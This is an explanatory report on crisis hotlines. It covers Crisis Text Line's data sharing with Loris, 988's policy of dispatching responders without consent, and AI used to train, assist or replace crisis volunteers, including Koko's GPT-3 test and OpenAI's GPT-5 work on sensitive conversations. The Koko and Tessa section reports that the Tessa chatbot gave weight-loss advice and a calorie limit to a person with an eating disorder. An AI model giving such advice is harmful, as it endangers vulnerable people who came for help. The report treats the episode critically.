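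In the journal's 2025 editorial, Eysenbach largely sides with the authors. He separates academic research from commercial use and argues that the Loris affair does not invalidate the rules for researchers. He points to evidence that people distrust commercial uses of health data more than research, and suggests that Crisis Text Line's "cardinal mistake" may have been promising never to share data commercially and then doing so. He also describes the Loris affair as coming after the paper, which is true of the public controversy, but the license came a year before the paper.

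I think Eysenbach is right that a good procedure for vetting researchers remains good even if the same organization later behaves badly elsewhere. But an editor can separate the two more easily than a texter, who sends one set of messages to one organization and cannot choose which department uses them. If a commercial deal makes people stop confiding in a crisis line, researchers lose data and counselors lose information they could use to help.

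The distinction between research and commerce is also not enough to judge whether a use of crisis conversations is acceptable, since university research can be useless and a company might build something that saves lives. Eysenbach cites a 2024 paper that offers better criteria for using de-identified data without explicit permission, including whether the work produces socially valuable knowledge, whether people know about it and can withdraw their data, and whether those affected have a say. Loris would have done badly on most of these criteria even if it had been a charity.

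### Since the sharing ended

A critic quoted by The Hedgehog Review (2022) said the affair damaged trust in other crisis lines too. This is plausible, but I have seen no good measurement of it. Use of Crisis Text Line does not seem to have collapsed. It had handled 6.7 million conversations by early 2022, according to The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line Responds to Scrutiny Over Sharing Data With For-Profit*, and nearly 10 million in the United States alone about three years later, according to Trujillo. That is a faster pace than before the scandal. But many texters may never have heard about Loris, and the totals don't measure whether those who had became more guarded.

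Crisis Text Line still shares anonymized conversations with researchers, and starting a conversation still counts as consent to its privacy policy. But the policy now begins with a short plain-language summary, and anyone can text "DELETE" to ask the organization to erase their records. Since 2023, an institutional review board has overseen the organization's own research and its work with universities. In August 2026, Crisis Text Line (2026) announced that it would help Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute develop standards for how AI products handle self-harm and suicide.

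Trujillo says the organization cut all ties with Loris in 2022 and required it to return or delete the data. Deleting the conversations does not by itself remove what a model has already learned from them. Vice pointed out at the time that nobody had said whether Loris would keep selling the products it had built with texters' data. In October 2025, the analytics company Contentsquare (2025) completed its purchase of Loris. It now sells a product called Conversation Intelligence, "powered by Loris".

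## 988 and the case against dispatch without consent, 2020 to 2026

In July 2020, the Federal Communications Commission ordered American phone companies to connect 988 to the national suicide line by July 2022. The argument over nonconsensual dispatch had mostly stayed among people who ran, studied or used crisis lines until the new number made it public, partly because many more people heard of the service. Nearly three in four Americans knew of 988 by the summer of 2026, up from 18 percent before the launch, according to a poll described by NAMI California (2026), a mental health advocacy group.

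One aim listed in SAMHSA's *988 Appropriations Report* was to "reduce reliance on the police" by linking centers with mobile crisis teams. Someone told to dial 988 instead of 911 could reasonably conclude that the police will not come. But the network still required its centers to send emergency services to some callers who refused them. The Lifeline's argument that callers implicitly give it some responsibility for their safety is weaker if they chose 988 to avoid the police.

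### The current rule

The Lifeline replaced its old policy on December 27, 2022, and revised the new one in June 2024, with another review due in May 2026. Counselors must still send emergency services without consent as a last resort. Mad in America, an outlet critical of psychiatry, reported that the new policy dropped the term "active rescue". It quoted Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, an activist and former crisis line director, who said that functionally the policy was "not that different".

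She is right about the final step, but the steps before it have changed. The 988 Lifeline now says centers would ideally require a supervisor's approval before any dispatch, an idea the original policy's committee rejected. Centers must find out what alternatives to 911 exist nearby and seek a formal agreement with any local mobile crisis team. If no such team exists, they must document their efforts to persuade local agencies to provide one.

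The 988 Lifeline's guide also tells counselors to use judgment about what counts as an attempt in progress. For example, a person sitting on a ledge has taken action, but there may still be time to talk. The review form used after any dispatch includes questions about whether staff exhausted every other option and whether they asked about a psychiatric advance directive, a document in which a person states beforehand how they want to be treated in a crisis. It is hard to say whether these measures have reduced unwanted dispatch, because the best published figures end in 2023.

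### How many people this affects

Those figures come from *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper by the research director at Vibrant, which runs the network. Centers that reported data between late 2019 and 2023 answered 1,968,317 calls and sent emergency services in response to 38,759 of them, or 2.0 percent. Callers had consented to this in 16,779 of those calls and had not in 16,402. In the remaining 5,578, responders could not find the person, and the records do not show whether they had consented.

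Neither Vibrant nor SAMHSA has used these rates to calculate a current national total, but call volume allows a rough estimate. The network received 460,264 calls in July 2025, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. At that pace, it would receive about 5.5 million calls a year.

| Result of the call | Share of answered calls, 2019 to 2023 | Implied number per year at 5.5 million calls |
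|---|---|---|
| Dispatch with the caller's agreement | 0.85% | 47,000 |
| Dispatch without agreement | 0.83% | 46,000 |
| Dispatch, but responders did not find the person | 0.28% | 16,000 |
| All dispatches | 1.97% | 109,000 |

A reasonable guess is that 988 centers send emergency services to about 46,000 people a year without their consent, or roughly 126 a day. The true number could easily be a quarter lower. The rates apply only to answered calls, but some of the 5.5 million callers hang up or get no answer. A broader sample of 163 centers in 2021 had a lower rate, which would imply about 40,000 people a year. People who dial an easily remembered number may also be in less danger, on average, than those who looked up the old one.

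The number could also be higher. Call volume keeps growing, and the estimate leaves out about 2.6 million texts and chats a year, for which the white paper gives no rate. It also leaves out veterans who press 1 to reach their own line. Calls from worried friends and relatives may add more. The 163 centers recorded these calls separately and reported 1,316 dispatches without the agreement of the person at risk and 744 with it.

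SAMHSA has said that emergency responses usually have the caller's consent. In the main sample, only slightly more dispatches had consent than lacked it. The majority was larger at the national backup centers, which take calls that local centers miss, with 10,125 dispatches made with consent and 7,281 without.

Fewer than 2 percent of calls lead to a dispatch, but this often-cited figure is mainly reassuring to people who were never likely to get one. A lonely caller with no thought of suicide has almost no chance of an unwanted visit. Counselors classed about 66,000 of the calls as imminent risk, and there were about a quarter as many nonconsensual dispatches. That comparison is more relevant to someone deciding whether to admit that they plan to die tonight.

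Even that figure is approximate. Centers reported dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, so some dispatches may have gone to callers outside the imminent-risk group. Some centers submitted two different sets of numbers for the same month, and Drapeau kept the one with the higher imminent-risk counts. The number of local centers reporting fell from 92 to 20 over the period, and those that continued may not have been typical.

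### The critics' case and the Lifeline's replies

The most detailed attack on the policy is a 2024 advocacy report by Trans Lifeline, which runs a hotline that doesn't dispatch without consent. The organization has relevant experience, but it also has a stake in the outcome, since it complains that such lines cannot get 988 funding. Its researchers collected 210 survey responses and interviewed 26 people who had been through mental health crises. These accounts can show how an unwanted intervention goes wrong, but a survey of this kind can't show how often that happens.

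The report argues that police visits and forced hospitalization can injure people, cost them money and make the crisis worse, and that Black, disabled, poor and LGBTQ people face the greatest danger. It also accuses 988 of misleading the public by advertising itself as "private" and "confidential" without mentioning that a call can bring the police. This charge is harder to answer than the claims about how often harm occurs, because it would hold even if most dispatches went well. The Lifeline explains its policy on its website, but few people in crisis will have read it before they call.

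Secrecy was another complaint. Trans Lifeline's team filed public records requests with SAMHSA in July 2022 and June 2023, and sent questions to Vibrant and other hotline operators. The team says officials refused to disclose how often emergency interventions happened and how they ended. Vibrant partly disclosed how often they happened when it published Drapeau's white paper in 2024. "We haven't been this transparent in the past," Drapeau told CBS News in *Will 988 call the police?*. The white paper doesn't report what happened to people after responders arrived.

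Trans Lifeline wants hotlines to end nonconsensual dispatch, stop assessing suicide risk, and stop working with law enforcement. Ending risk assessment seems like a mistake if it means counselors no longer ask about suicide. Silent monitoring showed that counselors who failed to ask could miss people in serious danger, and counselors on a line that never sends anyone without consent still have to know when to offer an ambulance.

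The 988 Lifeline defends its policy with the older arguments about ambivalence and narrowed thinking, and adds that psychosis or drugs may further impair a caller's judgment. It also points out that the American Association of Suicidology and Lifeline Australia follow similar practices, which shows that the policy is conventional but is weak evidence that it works. Drapeau made a stronger argument to CBS News, that somebody has to respond when a caller has already hurt themselves and needs medical care. Many critics of police dispatch would probably accept an ambulance in that case, at least if the caller could no longer speak.

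The Lifeline requires counselors to learn how dispatch can harm callers. They must learn that police are armed, that encounters with people in distress can end in death, and that discrimination makes some callers less safe than others. Their training must also cover the cost of an ambulance and lost work, the danger to a gay teenager whose parents learn about the call when an officer comes to the door, and the risk that an involuntary intervention will deter people from seeking help again. The Lifeline and its critics therefore agree that dispatch does harm, but disagree about whether it prevents enough deaths to justify that harm.

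The Lifeline says it consulted its Individual and Family Lived Experience Committee about both versions of the policy. The committee includes people who have survived suicide attempts or lost someone to suicide. The Lifeline's statement does not include what the committee recommended, so readers can infer little from the consultation alone about whether people who have been suicidal accept the rule.

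### Choosing a center and finding a caller

Some of the alarm about 988 concerns the use of callers' locations, and people often confuse routing a call with sending an ambulance. The network needs only the phone's rough location to route a call, because it is choosing among about 200 centers, but someone has to know the building, and preferably the apartment, to send an ambulance.

988 routes calls to centers by approximate location, but as of March 2026 it still routed texts and chats by area code or zip code, according to GAO. A student with a Texas number who texts from Maine may reach a counselor in Texas. SAMHSA plans to route texts by approximate location by April 2027, as a federal rule requires.

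Routing calls by location could reduce police visits, because a local counselor is more likely to know of a mobile crisis team. The dispatch figures so far give little support for this. The national backup centers, whose counselors may be far from the caller, sent emergency services on 1.7 percent of calls, a slightly lower share than the local centers. But their callers may have differed from those of the local centers, and a distant counselor may find it harder to arrange a dispatch.

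988 counselors have to go through 911 to get a caller's exact location. Trans Lifeline says the 988 Lifeline's administrators have asked the federal government for the power to locate callers themselves, which Trans Lifeline regards as surveillance.

The case for giving counselors direct access to a person's exact location is that responders sometimes can't find the person. This happened in 14 percent of dispatches in Drapeau's main sample. Some of these people had probably gone somewhere else or given a false address to avoid being found, but others may have been unconscious a few doors away. Direct access would help responders reach them faster. It would also remove a small check, since a counselor now has to explain the emergency to someone at 911 before anyone looks for the phone. One compromise would be to limit direct access to attempts in progress, where minutes matter most and the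 counselor is not relying on a prediction.

### What involuntary hospitalization does in borderline cases

Dispatch often leads to an emergency room, where a doctor may hold the person against their will. When the Lifeline wrote its original policy, research on whether such holds help was mixed. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) offers much better evidence, though it comes from a single county and did not study crisis line callers.

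The study used records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Someone there who fears for a relative can call a county hotline. If an official approves the request, police take the relative to an emergency department. A physician must evaluate the relative within two hours and can hold them for up to five days.

Comparing people who were held with people who were released would be misleading, because doctors try to hold those in the most danger. The researchers got around this by using the fact that the next free physician takes the case. Some physicians are much stricter than others. Those near the lenient end held 64 percent of the people they evaluated, and those near the strict end held 93 percent. If patients get a strict or lenient doctor more or less by chance, then

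effect of being held = difference in outcomes between strict and lenient doctors' patients ÷ difference in the share held.

Suppose two doctors each see 100 similar people. The strict one involuntarily hospitalizes 93 of them and the lenient one 64. If the death rate were 0.29 percentage points higher among the strict doctor's patients, the 29 extra hospitalizations would account for the difference, and each would have raised the patient's risk of death by an average of one percentage point (0.29/29 = 0.01).

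In the study's 16,630 first evaluations between 2014 and 2023, being held raised the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1 percent to about 2.1 percent. It also raised the chance of a violent crime charge from 3.3 percent to 5.9 percent. These estimates apply only to people whom some doctors would hold and others would release, about 43 percent of those evaluated. People in such clear danger that every doctor would hold them might still benefit from being held.

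Hospitalization seems to have reduced people's earnings by $1,128 in the following quarter, about 19 percent of what those with jobs had been earning, and led more people to enter a homeless shelter for the first time. The researchers found no clear increase in outpatient care or in people taking their medication.

The study's design is strong. Strict and lenient doctors saw patients who looked alike on the traits the researchers could measure, and the results held up when the researchers changed the sample and the method in many ways. But the county holds an unusually large share of the people it evaluates, perhaps partly because of a fatal shooting at a psychiatric hospital in 2012. In a place that holds fewer people, the borderline cases would be sicker and might gain more from a hospital stay. The study also combined suicides with overdoses, so it doesn't establish that suicides alone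 doubled.

A reader of *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), the researchers' summary on Liberty Street Economics, objected that the effects were not significant in several subgroups, including people referred by the police. The researchers replied that those groups were too small to tell. This is a fair answer, but it means these data can't show which borderline patients the hospital harms.

Another part of the study is closer to what a crisis line does. Emanuel and colleagues estimated the effect of being picked up and evaluated at all by comparing people whose cases went to officials who approved nearly every evaluation request with people whose cases went to stricter officials. They found no significant effect on deaths or violent charges, although the estimates were very imprecise and leaned toward harm.

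By a rough calculation, hospitalization would cause about five deaths within three months if responders went to 1,000 unwilling callers, hospitals held half of them, and the Pittsburgh estimate applied to everyone held. Dispatch would have to prevent more than five deaths to save lives overall. It could easily do that if all 1,000 callers had begun an attempt, though most of them then wouldn't be borderline cases and the estimate wouldn't apply. It might not prevent that many if no attempt had begun and counselors were acting on a prediction. A rule that allows unwanted dispatch only when an attempt is under way therefore looks easier to defend than the present one.

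### Police and teams without police

A police visit can do harm before anyone reaches a hospital. The Lifeline's white paper can't show how often this happens, because it sorts dispatches only by whether the caller agreed and whether responders found the caller. CBS News noted that it does not separate police from paramedics. If one unwanted dispatch in a thousand ended in a serious injury, about 46 people would be injured each year, and a single center might go years without learning of a case. In April 2024, SAMHSA drew up a plan for states to report how many contacts lead to a police response. Those reports would be a useful start, but they would leave out what the police did.

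Both sides favor mobile crisis teams as the alternative, and the teams have spread. KFF, a health policy research group, reports in *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) that 34 states had teams available statewide in 2024 and that the teams' volume had grown by 40 percent since 2022. The extra federal Medicaid money that helped some communities pay for them runs out in 2027. In *Statement from DHS* (2023), Allegheny County DHS responded to the hospitalization research by pointing to a program that lets behavioral health workers answer some 911 calls.

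These teams can't replace an ambulance for someone who is already badly hurt, and some include police. The 988 Lifeline's guide classifies co-responder teams, which usually pair a clinician with a police officer, as mobile crisis response rather than as first responders. A center could therefore send an officer to an unwilling caller without recording an emergency dispatch. The policy's mandatory supervisory review might not apply either, because it covers requests to 911 centers. The center would still have to confirm that the team reached the person. If such teams become common, the official dispatch rate could fall even though police visit as many callers as before.

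### Does fear keep people from calling?

In an April 2023 Pew Charitable Trusts and Ipsos poll of 5,052 American adults, 41 percent worried that contacting 988 would bring law enforcement, 40 percent that they would have to go to a hospital and 23 percent that they would end up in jail, according to Drapeau. CBS News gave a much lower figure for the same survey, about one in five, possibly because it used a different question or subgroup.

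The poll was large, but it sampled the general public, most of whom were not suicidal. Someone can worry about the police and still call when things get bad enough. Others may call but hide how bad things are, which would make the counselor's judgment less reliable and would not show up in any count of calls. The poll therefore shows that the fear is common, but not how many people it keeps from calling or speaking openly.

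Black Health's *What Happens When You Call 988* cites a 2026 scoping review that found Black Americans often go to 911 or an emergency room instead of a hotline, partly because they mistrust crisis services and fear punishment. If so, fear of the police is leading some people to call 911, which is more likely than a hotline to send police.

*Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. Fear must explain some of this, but people may also prefer to talk to a friend, doubt that a stranger can help, or not think of their trouble as a crisis. A better study would ask people who had recently been suicidal whether they considered calling, what they expected to happen, and whether they held anything back.

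There is now some evidence that calling 988 saves lives, which raises the stakes of the debate over dispatch. KFF describes a study in which suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11 percent lower after the launch of 988 than expected from the earlier trend. NAMI California puts the difference at nearly 4,400 deaths among teenagers and young adults in two and a half years, and says it was larger in the ten states where calls grew most. Other changes in those states may explain part of the gap. Defenders of dispatch can point out that deaths fell below the trend under the current policy, and critics can reply that more people would be alive if fewer were afraid to call. Neither side can settle the question with this study, because every center in the network had to follow the same rule.

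Trust may also depend on who answers. 988 offered a specialized service for LGBTQ young people from March 2023 until the Trump administration ended it in July 2025. By then, the service had accounted for about a tenth of all contacts. KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line* reported in October 2026 that the health department was restoring it under pressure from Congress. The service did not exempt callers from dispatch, but closing it while its use was growing removed counselors whom some young people might have trusted more.

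### Lines that send nobody without consent

Crisis lines that refuse to dispatch responders without consent have existed for decades. Bernard Mayes started one of the first American hotlines in San Francisco in the early 1960s, offering "unconditional listening" from an "anonymous ear". Trans Lifeline and Samaritans NYC still work in roughly the same way. Only about 200 of the country's 573 hotline centers belonged to the 988 network in 2024, according to KFF, though many of the others may also send responders without the caller's consent.

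A crisis center must accept nonconsensual dispatch to join the 988 network, and centers outside the network cannot receive 988 funds. Trans Lifeline fears that this will eliminate lines that don't dispatch without consent. That would be a loss even for people who support the 988 rule, because nobody could find out whether another kind of line works better, and callers who will never trust a line that might send the police would have no line they trust.

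Trans Lifeline's report is more persuasive on what callers want than on whether they live longer. Anonymous lines can rarely follow up with callers. Their callers would also be hard to compare with 988's, because people who choose a line that doesn't dispatch without consent may be more frightened of hospitals, more determined to die or better informed.

Researchers could still learn a good deal without knowing which callers later died. Both kinds of line could invite callers to take the same anonymous survey, asking whether they had told the counselor everything and whether they would call again. Lines that dispatch without consent could also test a plain warning about it in their recorded greeting, then compare how many people hang up and how many disclose suicidal thoughts with and without the warning. If the warning deterred few people, 988 could be honest about its policy with little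 harm. If it deterred many, some of them have presumably been calling without knowing about the policy.

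## AI as trainer, assistant and substitute for crisis volunteers, 2021 to 2026

Before 2020, crisis lines mainly used AI to decide whom counselors should answer first. Once language models could write believable messages, crisis lines and their suppliers also began using them to simulate callers for volunteer training, help volunteers write replies, review volunteers' work, and answer in volunteers' place. The stakes are much higher when a chatbot replaces a volunteer than when it simulates a caller, because a bad reply goes straight to someone in distress, while a bad simulation wastes a trainee's time.

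### Practicing on simulated callers

The Trevor Project, a suicide prevention organization for LGBTQ young people, introduced its Crisis Contact Simulator in 2021. Trainees messaged "Riley", a simulated teenager in North Carolina who feels anxious and depressed. The organization had more than 700 volunteers on its chat and text services and wanted to triple that number within the year. But role play took up staff time, and nearly 70 percent of the volunteers worked nights and weekends. Trainees still did some role plays with instructors, and the organization promised that young people would always reach a human counselor. In December, The Trevor Project (2021) added "Drew", a persona with a different level of risk.

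*AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling*, a 2026 ethics paper, traces the use of computer-simulated patients in training to PARRY, a 1972 program that imitated a paranoid patient so that psychiatrists could practice interviewing. PARRY followed fixed rules and couldn't improvise as a language model can.

According to CrisisTalk, an online publication about crisis care, practice with the Trevor simulator made trainees more comfortable asking about suicide directly. That would be valuable if it carried over to real calls, since counselors had not asked the question in about half of silently monitored calls. Two people who had worked on the simulator founded ReflexAI in 2022 to supply similar tools to other lines. Its customers include Lines for Life, the Veterans Crisis Line and a large 988 center run by Volunteers of America Western Washington.

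ReflexAI's own study from that last center, *Increased Practice Simulations and Feedback Results in Stronger 988 Counselor Performance* (2025), covers 174 counselors and 41,993 contacts. Counselors who had completed at least eight simulations earned the top overall rating in 17 percent more conversations than those who had completed fewer than four. The gap was 18 percent for suicide risk screening and 16 percent for empathy. Counselors who had completed four to seven simulations did only 2 to 5 percent better than the lowest group.

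This is fairly weak evidence that the simulations caused the improvement. Nobody assigned counselors to do more of them, and the keenest counselors probably did the most. ReflexAI's software both gave the training feedback and graded the real calls, so counselors may partly have learned what the software rates highly. The size of the gap is also unclear. If the lowest group earned the top rating in half its conversations, "17 percent more" could mean 58.5 percent or 67 percent.

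Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized study, *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, with 94 people who had less than a year of counseling experience. Each had a ten-minute text chat with a simulated patient, practiced on another for 20 minutes, and had a final ten-minute chat with a third. During the practice, half could also read AI feedback on each message, with an explanation and an alternative wording. Software then compared the first and last chats.

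| Change in share of messages, in percentage points | Practice only | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 (not significant) |
| Strong reflections of what the patient said | +1.4 (not significant) | +3.7 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (not significant) | +6.6 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 (not significant) |

People who only practiced became less empathic. Louie and colleagues suggest that this came from how the simulated patients behaved. The patients reacted skeptically to advice, so trainees learned to give bad advice less often. But the patients responded in much the same way to warm and cold messages, so trainees weren't rewarded for warmth. The practice-only group also grew more confident about listening and asking questions. On average, they went from underrating their own skills in these areas by about 12 percentile points to overrating them by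 about 6.

The study lasted 75 minutes, left out suicidal patients, and had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether simulated callers are better or worse than role play with staff. The final chats were also with simulated patients. The models that scored the chats and the model that gave feedback were trained on the same expert-annotated conversations, which could have inflated the feedback group's scores. Even so, a 15-point difference in empathy between randomly assigned groups is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that crisis lines should worry more about the quality of the feedback than about how realistic the caller sounds.

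Work on simulators for suicide prevention itself is less advanced. Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, piloted one for practicing safety plans, mainly to see whether professionals would accept it. *A step toward the future?*, a before-and-after study, tested a simulator for people learning to ask about suicide and refer someone to help. Several of the same researchers then examined the AI's feedback in *Validating GenAI feedback in suicide prevention training* (Haber, Levi-Belz and colleagues, 2026). None of this work shows that training with a simulator improves outcomes for real callers.

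Some emergency call centers already have people check the feedback that AI gives trainees. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes a system that plays callers in 57 kinds of incident and assesses how well trainees follow the center's protocols. Before trainers use its assessments for coaching, staff check them against the recordings. This takes some of the time the system saves, but it seems worthwhile because trainees usually can't tell when the feedback is wrong.

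### Reviewing calls and suggesting replies

Crisis lines also use AI to check counselors' real work. Lines for Life reports that most call centers listen to about 3 percent of their calls each month, as it once did. Software now assesses every contact at the center in Washington State.

Reviewing everything could make a big difference for mistakes that counselors don't notice. The 174 counselors in ReflexAI's study averaged about 241 contacts each. Suppose one of them forgot to ask about suicide in 5 percent of those, or 12 contacts. If a supervisor heard a random 3 percent of the calls, the chance of missing all 12 would be

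0.97¹² ≈ 0.69.

So the supervisor would probably never find out. Software that checked every call could find the pattern even if it missed some of the 12, provided it didn't also flag hundreds of good calls. ReflexAI's study does not report how often the software's ratings matched those of human reviewers, so it is hard to know how close the software comes to this.

Another use of AI is to predict which volunteers will improve. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), a study that Crisis Text Line supported, bases these predictions on the line's conversations, with identifying details removed by the line beforehand. The researchers kept the data on their own servers and sent none of it to outside AI services. They want platforms to use the predictions to help every volunteer improve, but a line short of supervisors might be tempted to use them to decide which volunteers to let go.

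Suggesting replies brings AI closer to the person in distress. The best-known trial tested HAILEY, a tool that read a peer supporter's draft and suggested sentences to insert or swap in, such as "It must be a real struggle!" in place of "Don't worry!" The supporter could accept, rewrite or ignore the suggestions. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 300 supporters from TalkLife, an online peer support platform, to write replies to ten posts each, with or without HAILEY.

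Other TalkLife users judged the AI-assisted reply more empathic 46.9 percent of the time and the unassisted one 37.4 percent of the time, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, users favored the assisted reply in about 56 percent of comparisons, a modest advantage. The average automatic empathy score rose from 1.48 to 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 6. The paper's abstract reports this as a 19.6 percent gain, but the average assisted reply still scored in the bottom third of the scale.

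The gain was 39 percent among supporters who said they found writing replies hard. They said so after the experiment, when using HAILEY might already have changed how hard they found the task. The groups being compared may therefore have differed for reasons other than HAILEY, so this gain may not be a good reason to offer the tool to people who struggle.

HAILEY's results also don't transfer easily to a crisis line. Sharma and colleagues ran the trial away from the live platform and left out posts about suicide and self-harm. The people who had written the posts never rated the replies. The trial didn't test whether supporters wrote better replies once the tool was gone, and Louie and colleagues cite research in which learners became dependent on live suggestions.

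For *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, Stephen Neville (2025) interviewed Crisis Text Line volunteers who, without approval, used ChatGPT to proofread messages or look up what to say about a problem, and one who pasted in parts of real conversations. Neville points out that the line already gives volunteers vetted material, and that texters may assume the advice they get comes from that material. Pasting in a conversation is worse because it gives the texter's words to another company.

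Crisis Text Line's *Code of Conduct*, updated in March 2026, prohibits volunteers from using outside AI to draft replies, pasting conversations into it, or asking it about the line's own protocols. The ban on pasting in conversations is easy to justify on privacy grounds. The ban on asking about protocols is stricter than privacy requires, but it protects the line's promise of contact between humans and spares supervisors from judging which uses are harmless. It will be hard to enforce against a volunteer working alone at home, who can open an AI tool in another window.

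Crisis Text Line tells texters less about its use of AI than it tells volunteers. In its privacy policy, it says that automated processes may rank texters by urgency, but it mentions no other use of AI. The policy also lets staff and contractors use conversations to analyze, audit and improve the service. That wording is broad enough to cover AI review of transcripts, though few readers would realize this.

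### Koko and Tessa

In October 2022, Koko, another peer support service, let supporters use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to write whole replies, which they could then edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people received some 30,000 of these messages. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Koko's co-founder Rob Morris said that people rated them significantly higher than messages humans wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. Koko stopped after a few days because the exchanges "felt kind of sterile."

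Morris described the test on Twitter in January 2023. He wrote that the approach "didn't work" once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, and many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* quotes the medical ethicist Art Caplan, who thought this was exactly how to set back the use of AI in mental health. Morris replied that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He said that Koko had explained the bot when users joined and that each message carried a note saying a supporter had written it "in collaboration with Koko Bot". He also told Hepburn, in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, that both senders and recipients had opted in.

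If Morris is right, Koko didn't hide the AI, and the harshest accusation against it is false. But knowing that a bot helped write a message is different from agreeing to take part in an experiment on distressed people. No ethics board reviewed the test, and Gizmodo reported that a private company outside formal medical care didn't need that review. The label could also overstate the supporter's role, because supporters could send the bot's draft unchanged.

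The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, closed its helpline in 2023. The service had run for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people had used it the year before, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. The decision followed a staff vote to unionize, as CBS News reported in *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. In March, NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers that the organization would turn to Tessa, a chatbot it had helped fund. She later said that closing the helpline and turning to Tessa were separate decisions, and that NEDA hadn't meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection as the helpline.

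Tessa's designers had written all its responses in advance, because they thought generative AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders. One of them, the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, said this version "couldn't go off the rails". But in 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that could generate new answers. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's founder said the contract covered this change, while Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about it and NEDA would have refused.

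In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon gave her weight-loss advice, including a calorie limit. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

Generative AI may not explain everything that went wrong. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity had reported Tessa for telling her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. Cass says this answer came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Whoever is right, the public was no longer using the chatbot the researchers had tested. NEDA could have reduced the risk by requiring Cass to get approval for every change and repeat the safety tests afterward. It could also have kept the helpline open until it knew how Tessa performed.

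### Whether disclosing AI lowers trust

In an Australian survey that Neville describes, the general public and people who used Lifeline, the country's main crisis service, strongly preferred to speak with a real person. About half said that knowing the service relied on "automated technology" would make them less likely to contact it. This is worrying for any line that plans to announce its use of AI. But "automated technology" could mean a chatbot or software that orders the queue, and people may act differently in a crisis than they expect to.

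Koko's ratings suggest the opposite. If every AI-assisted message carried a label, recipients rated those messages more highly than unassisted ones despite seeing it. But according to Morris they had opted in, so they were probably more open to AI than most people. A high rating for one message also doesn't show that the recipient would want to confide in the service again.

Neville also cites research by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who found that disclosing AI use reduces trust. They call this a "transparency dilemma", because hiding it can do more damage if people find out. Hiding it is riskier for a crisis line than for most organizations. The psychiatrist John Torous told Hepburn that people who don't know whether they are talking to a person or a chatbot won't share what they are going through, and that companies that deceive their users have "poisoned the whole space for everyone."

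A specific disclosure would probably reduce trust less than a vague one. "Software sorts the queue, and a person writes every reply" answers the question most texters would care about, while "we use AI to improve our services" may lead them to imagine the worst. Trans Lifeline goes further and says machine learning doesn't shape its support at all. Nobody seems to have tested these wordings on people seeking help in a crisis, though a line could do so cheaply by varying its automated first message.

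### What a chatbot has in place of a volunteer's training

People bring suicidal thoughts to general-purpose chatbots, so these chatbots act as substitutes for crisis volunteers whether or not their makers want them to. In October 2025, OpenAI described in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* how it trained a new version of its GPT-5 model for these conversations, with help from more than 170 clinicians over several months.

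OpenAI began with written guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and what a good or bad response looks like. Outside experts reviewed the definitions and policies. Clinicians also wrote ideal responses and rated responses from different models. OpenAI then trained the model further to follow the guides more closely. Finally, it tested the model on hard conversations, using software to grade whether each response complied. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, the software scored the new version 91 percent compliant and the previous one 77 percent.

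Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and older ones. They found that the new model gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide than GPT-4o, an older model. But they agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 percent of judgments, which Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported as disagreement on as much as 29 percent.

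The raw figure is hard to interpret, because people who rate at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If every clinician approved half of the responses, two of them would agree half the time by chance, and 71 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.42. If every clinician approved 80 percent, two of them would agree 68 percent of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and the same 71 percent would give a kappa of about 0.09, barely better than chance. OpenAI's announcement described the reliability as "fair" but did not include the approval rates.

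Some disagreement among experts is normal. Pairs of the three counseling experts who labeled chats for Louie and colleagues agreed on 79 percent of judgments about strong empathy and 73 percent about strong questions. OpenAI had also chosen hard conversations, and its clinicians would presumably agree more often about easy ones.

The disagreement does change the meaning of a score like 91 percent, which measures how often the model followed OpenAI's guide. A clinician who disagrees with the guide could fail many of the responses that pass under it. Suppose one clinician wants the model to give a hotline number immediately and another wants it to listen first. OpenAI has to pick one approach, or blend them, for hundreds of millions of users. Crisis lines never settled their own version of this dispute either, but a caller in New York could choose between a line that traced calls and one that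 didn't. Publishing the kinds of cases their experts disagree on, and explaining which side the companies took, would help.

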